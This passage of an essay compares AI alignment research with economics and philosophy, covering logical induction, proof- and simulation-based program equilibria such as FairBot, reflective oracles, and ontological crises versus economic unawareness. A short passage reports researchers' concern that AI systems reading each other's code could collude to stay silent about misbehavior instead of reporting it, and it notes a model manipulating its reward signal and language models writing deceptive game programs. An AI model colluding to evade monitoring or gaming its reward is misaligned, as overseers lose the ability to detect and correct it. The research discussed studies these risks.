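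Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer worked at Carnegie Mellon University, but Demski was at MIRI, so this is only partly outside use. A clearer case is *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), by Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, two computer scientists at the University of Warwick. They call logical induction the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty, but want something else. They object that it takes a set of axioms for granted and can't explain why anyone should trust them. They would like the explanation to be that the axioms make a lot of money on the market. They also object that logical induction cannot easily be extended beyond formal logic, and that it does not address how a claim about one number relates to the claim that some number has the same property.

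The last complaint is too strong. If one claim provably implies another in arithmetic, the final prices are consistent with that implication. But a logical inductor doesn't guarantee that confidence in a general law approaches certainty as the instances accumulate, and Garrabrant and colleagues had already explained why no computable method that is consistent in the limit can guarantee this.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a market in which traders pay to play a game. A player defends the claim that some number passes every one of infinitely many tests by naming a finite set of candidates. An opponent then chooses a finite set of tests, and a calculation decides who wins $1. This avoids waiting for a proof, but the price may not reflect traders' confidence in the claim. A trader who is confident that such a number exists may still pay little to play, because she has no idea how to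 find it.

### Pettigrew's theory and what philosophers want

Pettigrew, a philosopher, began his article after an invitation to a Harvard workshop on bounded rationality in October 2019, three years after MIRI's preprint. He cites Hacking, Garber and Gaifman but not the work on logical induction. The two groups were not complete strangers, since Garrabrant and his co-authors cite work by the philosopher Catrin Campbell-Moore, whom Pettigrew thanks for her help. The missing citation is weak evidence about what Pettigrew thought of the result, or whether he knew of it.

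Pettigrew develops Hacking's proposal into a fuller theory. Suppose that someone has opinions about three sentences, A, B and C, and that C is "A or B". If she hasn't noticed this, all eight combinations of true and false are personally possible, and she can give the three sentences any probabilities she likes. Once she notices it, only four combinations remain personally possible. Her probability for C must then be at least as high as her probability for A and her probability for B, and no higher than their sum. If she then learns that A and B can't both be true, her probability for C must equal that sum.

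He also says how her probabilities should change. Suppose she has noticed what C means and assigns probability 2/12 to A and B both being true, 1/12 to only A being true, 6/12 to only B, and 3/12 to neither. A then has probability 1/4 and C has probability 3/4. If she works out that A and B are not both true, she removes the first possibility and scales up the others in proportion. A's probability falls to 1/10 and C's to 7/10. Pettigrew proves that a person who plans to respond in any other way is open to a Dutch book.

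One objection is that this theory excuses laziness, because someone who never does any logic rules out very few worlds. Pettigrew answers with a theorem by I. J. Good, the statistician who had noticed the conflict with omniscience. It implies that information that takes no effort to get never makes a person's decisions worse by her own estimate. Thinking does take effort, but a person ought to do it when the expected improvement in her decisions outweighs that effort. So a logic teacher who doubts a simple law is irrational, but a beginner who doubts it may not be. An ideal agent, who can think without effort, should know every logical truth.

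The plausible worlds in logical induction closely resemble Hacking's personally possible worlds, since both sets shrink as reasoning rules worlds out. But Pettigrew wants to use Hacking's worlds to judge whether a particular person is rational today, given what she has worked out so far. Logical induction can't be used for this, because a market can satisfy its criterion and still charge 90 cents today for a share in "1 + 1 = 2". Nor can it be used to work out whether another hour of thought would be worthwhile for that person, or how confident she should be about one famous conjecture that belongs to no obvious series.

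Oesterheld and colleagues reply to the last demand by saying that no theory can tell people in practice what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In their view, a theory of bounded rationality has to settle for agents that learn from many similar problems. They likewise concede that their agent does not have to start out treating distant binary digits of pi as 50-50, though it must eventually do so.

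This is a good reply to anyone who wants a formula for the right odds, but Pettigrew does not ask for one. He allows a range of opinions and judges each person by her own reasoning. This tolerance causes trouble when he says how much people should think. Suppose someone can buy a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if a certain digit of pi is a 7. If she gives this a probability of 10%, she will refuse the ticket unless she works out the digit first. Working it out has a one in ten chance of earning her 50 cents, so it is worth 5 cents to her. If she gives it 99% for no reason, she will want the ticket anyway, and working out the digit is worth only half a cent. If the calculation takes a cent's worth of effort, Pettigrew's theory implies that she should do it if she starts at 10% but not if she starts at 99%. A reasoner who keeps giving 99% to such claims, digit after digit, does fail the logical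 induction criterion, but the criterion doesn't specify by which digit she should have stopped.

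## Programs that read each other's code: game theory and Löb's theorem

Logical induction is about what to believe before anyone has found a proof. MIRI's researchers also studied what programs can do with proofs about one another. Game theorists already knew by the 1980s that two programs that read each other's code can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. MIRI contributed a program that can cooperate with a partner that doesn't have to be an exact copy of it. Computer scientists have built on the idea, but there is little sign that economists have.

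### What game theorists already had

Suppose two players each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player therefore gets 1 more point by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does.

In the 1980s the economist Ken Binmore considered players that are computer programs and exchange their code before the game, though he still thought cooperation irrational. For this setting, R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that compares the opponent's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot. If one player submits CliqueBot, the other gets a payoff of 2 by submitting it too, but at most 1 by submitting any other program,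 because CliqueBot then defects.

Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered the program in 2004 and built a general theory around it. His program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, so no player could do better by submitting a different one. He also proved what game theorists call a folk theorem, which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) restate in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. For any payoffs that the players could get by choosing their strategies independently, there is a program equilibrium that achieves them, provided that each player gets at least as much as she could if the others tried to minimize her payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma this minimum is 1, so there is an equilibrium in which one program always cooperates and the other cooperates three-quarters of the time, for average payoffs of 1.5 and 2.25.

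*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proved a similar result for conditional commitments in general. It showed that a single commitment game with simple devices can produce all such payoffs in a two-person game. In 2012, Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes studied contracts that can refer to other contracts. They wrote each contract as an arithmetic formula that can mention the code number of the other player's formula.

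CliqueBot is fragile. If someone adds a comment to one copy, or if one programmer writes in C++ and the other in Python, the two programs defect against each other even though they do the same thing. A list of acceptable partners helps a little, but somebody has to write it in advance. Simulating the opponent also fails, because two programs that each begin by running the other never finish.

Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could gain by changing only her own program. This test starts from two programs that already match, so it doesn't detect the weakness. A theorist who wanted to know which payoffs are possible could therefore regard the problem as largely solved by 2010, but someone who expected strangers to write the programs could not.

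### Cooperation by proof

FairBot, the program at the center of the paper by Barasz and colleagues, looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is a proof and defects otherwise. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues included the proof with his permission. The result is hard to see because each program seems to be waiting for the other to go first, which suggests that both searches will fail and both programs will defect. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch reports that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to work out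 the outcome without a hint, and that all of them got it wrong at first.

The proof depends on Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that if arithmetic can prove □A → A, where □A means "there is a proof of A", then it can prove A. Critch illustrates how odd this is with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. The claim that if there is a proof of the hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true seems harmless. But if arithmetic could prove this claim, it could also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false.

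Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. □A → B and □B → A, because each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other one does.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B), from line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 2 and 3.
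5. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

This argument depends only on what the programs do, so it still works if two people write their FairBots in different languages. It also works if the programs search for proofs in somewhat different systems of axioms.

The result depends on which action requires a proof. A mirror image of FairBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, although its rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's. The proof is the same five lines with the actions swapped.

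FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it also finds a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For this second proof, PrudentBot uses arithmetic plus the assumption that arithmetic is consistent. It needs the extra assumption to cooperate with FairBot, because FairBot defects only when its search for a proof fails, and arithmetic alone cannot prove that the search will fail.

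| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a copy with an added comment | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

PrudentBot isn't the best possible program either. Barasz and colleagues found several obstacles to defining a best one, much as Luca Anderlini and David Canning had in earlier work on players that read each other's code.

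### Limited time and memory

These FairBots can search through infinitely many proofs, which no real program can do. Critch's version, FairBotₖ, checks only proofs of fewer than *k* characters and then stops. He counts characters rather than lines because a proof with only a few lines can still contain one too long for any computer to store.

Critch had to prove a new form of Löb's theorem for this. Suppose a statement p(*k*) depends on a number *k*, and the proof system can show, for every *k*, that p(*k*) is true if it has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters. If *f* grows fast enough, the system can also prove p(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. It follows that two FairBots with large enough limits cooperate. Critch's theorem also covers other pairs of programs with different limits, if each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will. The permitted proof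 length has to grow with the length of the opponent's code, because proofs about longer programs are longer.

The weak point of Critch's theorem is that it requires *k* to be "large enough". Levine (2026) lists how large *k* must be as an open problem in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey that invites mathematicians into the field. He asks for an explicit threshold for one particular proof system, though someone would first have to show that the system meets a condition of the theorem. Until that threshold is known, the theorem guarantees cooperation between programs that may need too much computation for anyone to run.

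Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, found a further difficulty: it is unknown whether FairBotₖ, however large *k* is, cooperates with a rather simple program that cooperates with it. That program looks for a proof that its opponent is one particular program, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. Against FairBotₖ its search fails, so it cooperates. FairBotₖ should then cooperate in return, but it first has to prove that the other program's search fails, and that proof may be longer than *k* characters. Whether it fits depends on how long a proof must be to show that a system has no contradiction of up to *n* characters, which is an unsolved problem in logic.

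Critch concluded from his theorem that classical game theory and CDT are inadequate for programs that reason about each other's code. A game theorist can accept the theorem and reject the conclusion. The person who submits FairBot makes an ordinary causal choice, since submitting a different program would cause the opponent to act differently, and a program equilibrium is by definition a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. Critch has a better case if the program itself is the agent. The opponent has already read its code by the time the program outputs "cooperate", so the output cannot cause the opponent's cooperation. CDT and functional decision theory disagree in the same way about Newcomb's problem, and the mathematics of FairBot does not settle the disagreement.

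### Cooperation by simulation

Proofs about a large neural network may be impossible to find, however much time a program has. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2018) gives an alternative that only has to run the opponent's program. With a small probability ε, Oesterheld's program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against Oesterheld's program and copies the opponent's move.

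Suppose ε is 5% and two such programs meet. The first runs the second with probability 95%, the simulated second program runs the first with probability 95%, and so on. Each call has a 5% chance of being the last, so a chain has 1/0.05 = 20 calls on average, including the first. It runs past 100 calls about 0.6% of the time. The last program in the chain cooperates without running its opponent, and every program above it copies that move, so both players always cooperate.

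No player gains by submitting a different program. If a player's program cooperates with probability *q*, then Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95*q*. With the payoffs above, the player's expected payoff is 1.1 + 0.9*q*, which rises from 1.1 for a program that always defects to 2 for one that always cooperates.

The program is practical but somewhat exploitable as a result, since it cooperates with a pure defector 5% of the time. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the program and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other, and that the pair is an equilibrium.

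With three players, the method may never end. Each program has two others to run, so with ε at 5% each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it runs the others with the beginning of the list removed, so every nested program has fewer steps left than the one that called it. Because the programs share a list, they can also check several simulated rounds to see who defected first.

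Programs based on simulation can reach any feasible payoffs strictly above each player's minimum if they share random numbers. Cooper and colleagues proved that without shared random numbers, these programs cannot reach all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem, but do not know exactly how much the programs can achieve.

Oesterheld cites an earlier forum comment in which Jessica Taylor described a closely related program. Her program gets the probability that its opponent will cooperate from an idealized device, without running the opponent, and usually cooperates with the same probability.

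### Reflective oracles and the grain of truth

The device in Taylor's comment is a reflective oracle. MIRI's researchers and their collaborators used such oracles to work on a problem that game theorists had left open since 1993.

That year Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who later helped prove the commitment folk theorem, studied players who repeat a game forever without knowing one another's strategies. Each player starts with beliefs about the others, updates them by the rules of probability, and always chooses a best reply to her current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium if each player gives some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the others' real strategies.

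The condition is very hard to meet because the other players are reasoning too. A player needs a list of strategies her opponent might use. Her opponent's real strategy is a best reply to a similar list, so the lists have to contain the best replies to themselves.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the list consists of strategies of the form "cooperate until round *t* or until the other player defects, then defect forever", plus one that never defects first. The best reply to any beliefs about this list is also on the list, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies, and the players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer on the list. Work after Kalai and Lehrer's, by John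 Nachbar and by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, showed that several reasonable conditions on such lists cannot all hold.

Players that are programs face a version of the same difficulty. If a program could always predict what any program will do, someone could write one that predicts its own output and does the opposite. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano avoided this contradiction in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) by having programs consult an oracle that answers some questions at random.

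A question to the oracle consists of a program, an input and a probability *p*. The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer 1 if the program outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, and 0 if the program outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − *p*. In the remaining cases, such as when the probability of outputting 1 is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

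Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is a case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

The same thing happens in matching pennies, where the first player wins if two coins show the same side and the second wins if they differ. If the oracle predicted that the first player would show heads, the second would show tails, and the first would then want to show tails too. The only consistent prediction is that each player shows heads half the time, which is also the game's Nash equilibrium. Neither player then cares which side she shows, so she can let the oracle's random answer decide.

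Leike and colleagues considered all the strategies that a program can carry out using a reflective oracle. This class includes every strategy that an ordinary computer can follow. It also includes best replies to a very wide range of beliefs about the class itself, as a grain of truth requires. They then proved that one reflective oracle is "limit computable", meaning that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that approaches each of the oracle's answers. Nobody can tell when a guess is good enough, so this is far from a practical algorithm.

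Their main result about behavior was for players who don't know the rules of the game either. Such a player may avoid an action that she wrongly thinks is disastrous and so never learn that it is safe. The players in this result therefore use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true. This makes them explore enough to eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium.

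The title of the 2016 paper claims more than the paper proves. Leike and Taylor returned to the problem with Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), where they write that the earlier paper did not "fully correctly formulate or prove" a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. The earlier paper concentrated on unknown games, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's players know the rules and don't use Thompson sampling.

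Wyeth and colleagues filled the gap by constructing a strategy that belongs to the class and gives some weight to every strategy in it. A player who models her opponents with this strategy does not rule out their actual strategies, and her best reply is also in the class. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies, so players who simply maximize expected payoff come close to an equilibrium in any computable repeated game.

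An economist could object that all the players consult the same oracle. Many reflective oracles are possible, and in a game with several equilibria the choice of oracle affects what the players expect from one another. Kalai and Lehrer wanted to explain how players come to have compatible expectations, and giving them a shared oracle assumes part of the answer. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that equilibria arise naturally insofar as it is natural to give players a common oracle. Even so, their solution covers every computable strategy, while earlier solutions covered only small classes of strategies.

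### Who has used these ideas

Computer scientists have built on the work on cooperation more than on most of MIRI's research. Critch's 2022 paper with Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley named the subject "open-source game theory" and listed open problems. Vincent Conitzer, an established researcher on game theory in computer science, has worked on it with Oesterheld and others. AAAI, a leading AI conference, published the paper by Cooper and colleagues in its game theory and economics track in 2025.

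Kovarik (2024) argues that game theorists have reason to care about problems involving prediction, because people can read an AI agent's code, which makes such problems concrete. Philosophers' thought experiments about prediction, by contrast, leave out how the predictor works, so they may be incoherent, and intuitions about them may mislead.

Duclaux and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zürich, worked out what happens when FairBotₖ meets its mirror image, a problem that Critch, Dennis and Russell had listed. In their proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must choose opposite actions. Because FairBotₖ can't be exploited, it must be the one that defects, while its mirror image cooperates. They checked this and their other results in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. AI models wrote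 most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. Duclaux and colleagues also found that one of the 2022 paper's examples was wrong.

Their experiments address what players will do when mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, a question the folk theorems leave open. They simulated populations of eight programs in which the more successful ones became more common. Every random starting mix they tried ended in full cooperation, and FairBotₖ was part of every fully cooperative equilibrium. The results depend on which programs are included, but three other selections gave similar results. Cooperation was generally harder to sustain when programs could learn less about one another.

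Duclaux and colleagues see this cooperation as a danger. Some safety methods rely on one AI system to report another's misbehavior, and two systems that can read each other may agree to stay silent. The theorems from MIRI's research on how programs could cooperate reliably now help to show when people should prevent such cooperation.

Other researchers have tested language models in these games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had models write programs that play against one another over repeated rounds. Some programs were cooperative and others deceptive, and the models adapted them from round to round. The setting is looser than FairBot's because a model can respond to an opponent's code without proving anything about it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) also studies cooperation between transparent players, and cites Tennenholtz, Barasz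 and colleagues, and a 2013 programming tournament on LessWrong.

The limited evidence about economists points the other way. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, a note in economic theory, proved that an equilibrium exists when each player's strategy is a function of the others' actions. Its short survey of earlier work runs from Thomas Schelling in 1960 to Tennenholtz and Kalai and colleagues, but doesn't mention FairBot or Löb's theorem. One note can't represent a profession, and this one didn't need either for its question. But the omission is easy to understand, because FairBot adds no payoffs to those that the folk theorems had already shown to be possible, and its advantage over CliqueBot matters most to people who have to write the programs.

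Like Critch, Oesterheld published his article in a journal, *Theory and Decision*, where Howard's had appeared thirty years earlier. The grain of truth problem is a better test of economists' interest, because economists posed it and spent years proving how hard it was. So far the people working on this solution have come from computer science and AI. When they finished the proof, Wyeth was in a computer science department, Hutter and Leike worked at AI companies, and Taylor was at a small research group.

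## Ontological crises and the economics of unawareness

In the grain of truth problem, players have to give some probability to what the others will really do. An agent whose model of the world leaves out the truth will sooner or later have to replace the model, and its goal may refer to things that the new model doesn't contain. De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology here is the set of things and states that a model recognizes. Economists had by then spent more than twenty years studying a related condition called unawareness. Someone who is unaware of a possibility doesn't have it in mind at all, which is different from giving it a low probability. Economists mostly study how discovering a possibility should change someone's beliefs, whereas de Blanc asked what should happen to an agent's goal when its model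 changes.

### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc, who worked at the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. Its beliefs have improved, but it can no longer tell which states its goal favors.

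A programmer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's perceptions, because the set of possible perceptions stays the same when the agent's model changes. Hutter's AIXI does this by maximizing a reward signal. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because programmers care about changes in the world, and the signal is only a proxy for those changes that the agent may learn to manipulate.

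His own procedure translates each state of the new model back into the old one and then applies the old utility function, *U*. The translation, φ, can be uncertain, so it gives each new state *s* a probability distribution over the old states *t*. The new utility is the average of the old ones:

U_new(*s*) = Σₜ φ(*t* | *s*) × U(*t*)

To find φ, de Blanc looks for two translations, one in each direction, that make the models agree as closely as possible. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the result back, we should get nearly what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold starting from the old model, and both models should predict similar sensory readings. A computer searches for the pair with the smallest total mismatch.

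De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table gives the best translation from ten runs of the search. The last column applies that translation to a different goal, standing in the third of the original four cells.

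| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. But this case is easy because the agent can see the right end, and its programmers could have defined the goal by that perception. The other goal, old cell 3, is harder because that cell was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end, and in the longer corridor these descriptions fit different cells. The procedure favors the cell next to the right end. If the programmers chose old cell 3 because it was two steps from the left end, this is the wrong cell, and comparing the two models' predictions could not reveal the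 mistake.

De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and movements stay the same. He hoped mainly to interest others in the problem.

### Why standard models leave no room for unawareness

Economists wanted to model unawareness partly because people cannot write contracts about events they have not thought of. The economist Oliver Hart, for example, recalled that when he planned a house, it did not occur to him that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wanted. He did not know about the regulations, and did not know that he didn't know.

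Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that the usual models of knowledge cannot describe this. In these models, an event *E* is a set of possible states of the world. K(*E*) is the set of states in which the agent knows *E*, and U(*E*) is the set of states in which she is unaware of it. Dekel and his co-authors impose three conditions:

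- An agent who is unaware of *E* does not know *E*, and does not know that she doesn't know it.
- An agent never knows that she is unaware of a specific event *E*.
- An agent who is unaware of *E* is also unaware of being unaware of it.

These look harmless, but together they rule out unawareness:

1. Suppose the agent is unaware of *E*. By the third condition, she is also unaware of the event U(*E*).
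2. By the first condition, applied to U(*E*), she does not know that she doesn't know U(*E*).
3. By the second condition, she never knows U(*E*), so "she does not know U(*E*)" is true in every state.
4. There is therefore something true in every state that she does not know. But standard models assume that agents know whatever is true in every state, so she cannot have been unaware of *E*.

Dekel and colleagues also tried a weaker assumption in the last step, that someone who is aware of a claim knows obvious truths about it, such as "if it is raining, it is raining". Under this assumption, an agent who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

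They concluded that the states in these models have two incompatible uses. Economists use them both as complete descriptions of the world and as the possibilities the agent has in mind. If the agent is unaware of something, the possibilities she has in mind should leave it out, so that it is neither true nor false in them. Economists adopted the result as a starting point, and EconPapers, an index of economics research, lists 142 citations to it.

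*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004; journal version 2006) replaced the single set of states with several, ordered by how much their states can describe. With two yes-or-no questions, one set has states that specify both answers, two sets have states that specify only one, and the last has a state that specifies neither. A projection maps each state in a richer set to a state in a poorer one by deleting answers. Someone unaware of the second question considers only states that don't specify its answer.

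Different people can then be unaware of different things. In one example, the owner of a firm knows that it may face a lawsuit but has never thought of a possible innovation, while a buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. Both are glad to trade at the firm's current value. In standard models, people who are commonly known to be rational would not make such a speculative trade.

### How reverse Bayesianism works

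Ordinary Bayesian learning removes possibilities, while *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) gives a rule for adding them. Suppose someone gives probability 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, then becomes aware of a third possibility, C, and gives it 0.2. The rule divides the remaining 0.8 between A and B in their old proportions.

| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
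| B | 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
| C | Not considered | 0.20 |

A is one and a half times as likely as B both before and after she becomes aware of C. If she later rules out C, ordinary Bayesian updating returns her probabilities for A and B to 0.6 and 0.4, which is why the rule is called reverse Bayesianism.

Karni and Vierø define a state by the consequence that each available act would have. With two acts and two consequences, there are 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence, as Europeans did when they learned that sex could transmit syphilis, raises the number to 3² = 9. Discovering a third act instead raises it to 2³ = 8, because each old state splits in two. The rule covers both cases. When a state splits, its parts together keep its old share of the probability.

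Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice, mainly that a discovery does not change how someone ranks gambles over the old consequences or acts that differ only in the old states. The theory does not determine how much probability C should get. They answer that Bayesian theory doesn't determine a person's initial probabilities either. This is fair, but the rule still doesn't help someone decide how seriously to take a discovery.

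Economists now use the rule in models of contracts, where many results depend on ratios of probabilities. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) addresses the problem that someone who points out a new possibility may have a motive for doing so. In its model, the rule applies only to possibilities that the person offering the contract still cannot rule out after considering the other side's motives.

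### The philosophers' objection and the replies

Several philosophers had adopted essentially the same rule. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that the rule is not a general requirement of rationality, because a new possibility can be evidence about old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after telling you she had to work late. You conclude that they are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning your surprise birthday party, which had not occurred to you. An affair now seems much less likely relative to friendship, and this change of mind seems reasonable.

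This example counts against Karni and Vierø's rule if the rule applies to every pair of rival claims, but not if it applies only to complete states, as it does in their model. Suppose you began with 0.8 for an affair and 0.2 for friendship, and now give 0.6 to a new state, "friends planning a party". The rule then gives 0.32 to an affair and 0.08 to friendship without a party. Their ratio is still 4 to 1, but friendship with or without a party now has a total probability of 0.68. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may be defensible for complete states, but leave open whether discovering an entirely new possibility can ever rationally change the relative probabilities of the old complete states.

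Their cinema example is harder to answer. You think tonight's foreign film is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy. You then realize that a film's language can be easy or difficult. You expect easy language because the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and you associate easy language with thrillers, so you become more confident that the film is a thriller. But the discovery only divides the old possibilities more finely, so the rule requires the probability of a thriller to stay at one half.

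A defender of the rule could say that you should have expected a thriller all along, because you already knew about the owner. Steele and Stefánsson reply that you could not draw that conclusion until you had thought of the distinction. Another defense separates the discovery, which keeps the old ratios, from a later step of ordinary learning, which changes them. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) shows how a person who follows the rule can appear to break it if we measure her beliefs only after both steps. Steele and Stefánsson consider this separation artificial in their examples, because nothing happens after the discovery to prompt the second step.

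In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to similar counterexamples from the philosopher Anna Mahtani by dividing the process differently. On his account, a theory must first explain how the agent revises her set of possibilities, and then state a rule for extending her old beliefs to the new set. Reverse Bayesianism is a candidate only for the second task.

Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, partly concedes the objection. He sees no clear reason to keep the old ratios when the set of possibilities behind them has turned out to be defective, and suggests that the rule suits minor discoveries better than ones that transform a person's outlook. In his generalization, the agent has several candidate sets of probabilities and acts on the one she trusts most. Suppose she gives a weight of 3/4 to a set that treats two claims as equally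 likely, and 1/4 to a set that makes the first claim twice as likely as the second. After a discovery, there may be four equally good ways to extend the first set, splitting its weight into 3/16 each, but only one way to extend the second, which keeps the full 1/4. She then switches to the second set. The agent can therefore change her mind, but the switch depends on how many extensions she considers, not on whether the discovery is evidence for either claim.

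### Which parts carry over to goals

Both literatures use revolutions in physics as examples, but for different purposes. Karni and Vierø discuss the discovery that light from a moving flashlight travels no faster than other light. In their account, this discovery changes which consequences people think an act can have, but people could already describe and value those consequences. Their assumption about gambles guarantees that the new utility function agrees with the old one on every old consequence. De Blanc's agent has no such guarantee, because the states it valued are missing from its new model. Schipper reports that he and a colleague tested Karni and Vierø's assumption in a 2017 experiment and could not reject it, but the participants discovered only additional prizes in lotteries.

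Projections carry over most directly, since de Blanc's translation also maps the new model to the old. If the new model only adds detail, a projection gives each new state the utility of the old state it maps to, without a search. But the modeler supplies the projection, whereas de Blanc's agent has to find its translation. A five-cell corridor isn't a four-cell corridor with more detail, so there is no exact projection from one to the other.

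Even an exact projection can give the wrong values. In the cinema example, you care about the difficulty of the language because your French and German are poor. Steele and Stefánsson use the case to make a point about belief, but it also involves a new preference for easy films over difficult ones. A projection would give an easy French thriller and a difficult one the same utility, because the old model did not distinguish them. An AI system that inherited its goal this way would be indifferent to any distinction its programmers had not thought of, however much they would have cared about it.

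De Blanc suggested that programmers might specify a whole family of possible models in advance and translate the goal into each before turning the agent on. This works only if the family includes the true model or something close to it. Some philosophers and economists cover the remaining cases by letting an agent assign a probability to a catch-all possibility, "something else". Karni and Vierø (2016) also assign a utility to consequences that nobody can yet describe. This is the closest economists have come to de Blanc's question, and it could help an agent decide how cautiously to explore. But after making a discovery, the agent still has to work out what its old goal implies about what it has found.

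Subject to the philosophers' objections, an agent can use reverse Bayesianism to compare its old hypotheses after it thinks of a new one, but not to decide what an old goal should mean in new terms. De Blanc's method works out which new possibilities correspond to which old ones, so it may be more useful to economists and philosophers than reverse Bayesianism is to him. Roussos's first stage needs an account of how the set of possibilities changes, and most economic models assume the correspondence.

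### Citations between the two literatures

There is no sign that either group has used the other's work. De Blanc cites only Hutter's work on AIXI. Steele and Stefánsson do not cite De Blanc, and neither Karni and Vierø nor Schipper mentions alignment research when surveying related work. A web search for both subjects together and a preprint search for each found no paper that connected them. These searches did not include a citation index and could easily have missed a passing reference. De Blanc never uses the word "unawareness", so an economist searching for it would not find his paper.

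In the survey *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, the economist Naudé (2023) lists unstable utility functions among the alignment problems that economic theory could help with, but says economists have so far contributed little to alignment. Some of their most direct contributions draw on the theory of incomplete contracts.

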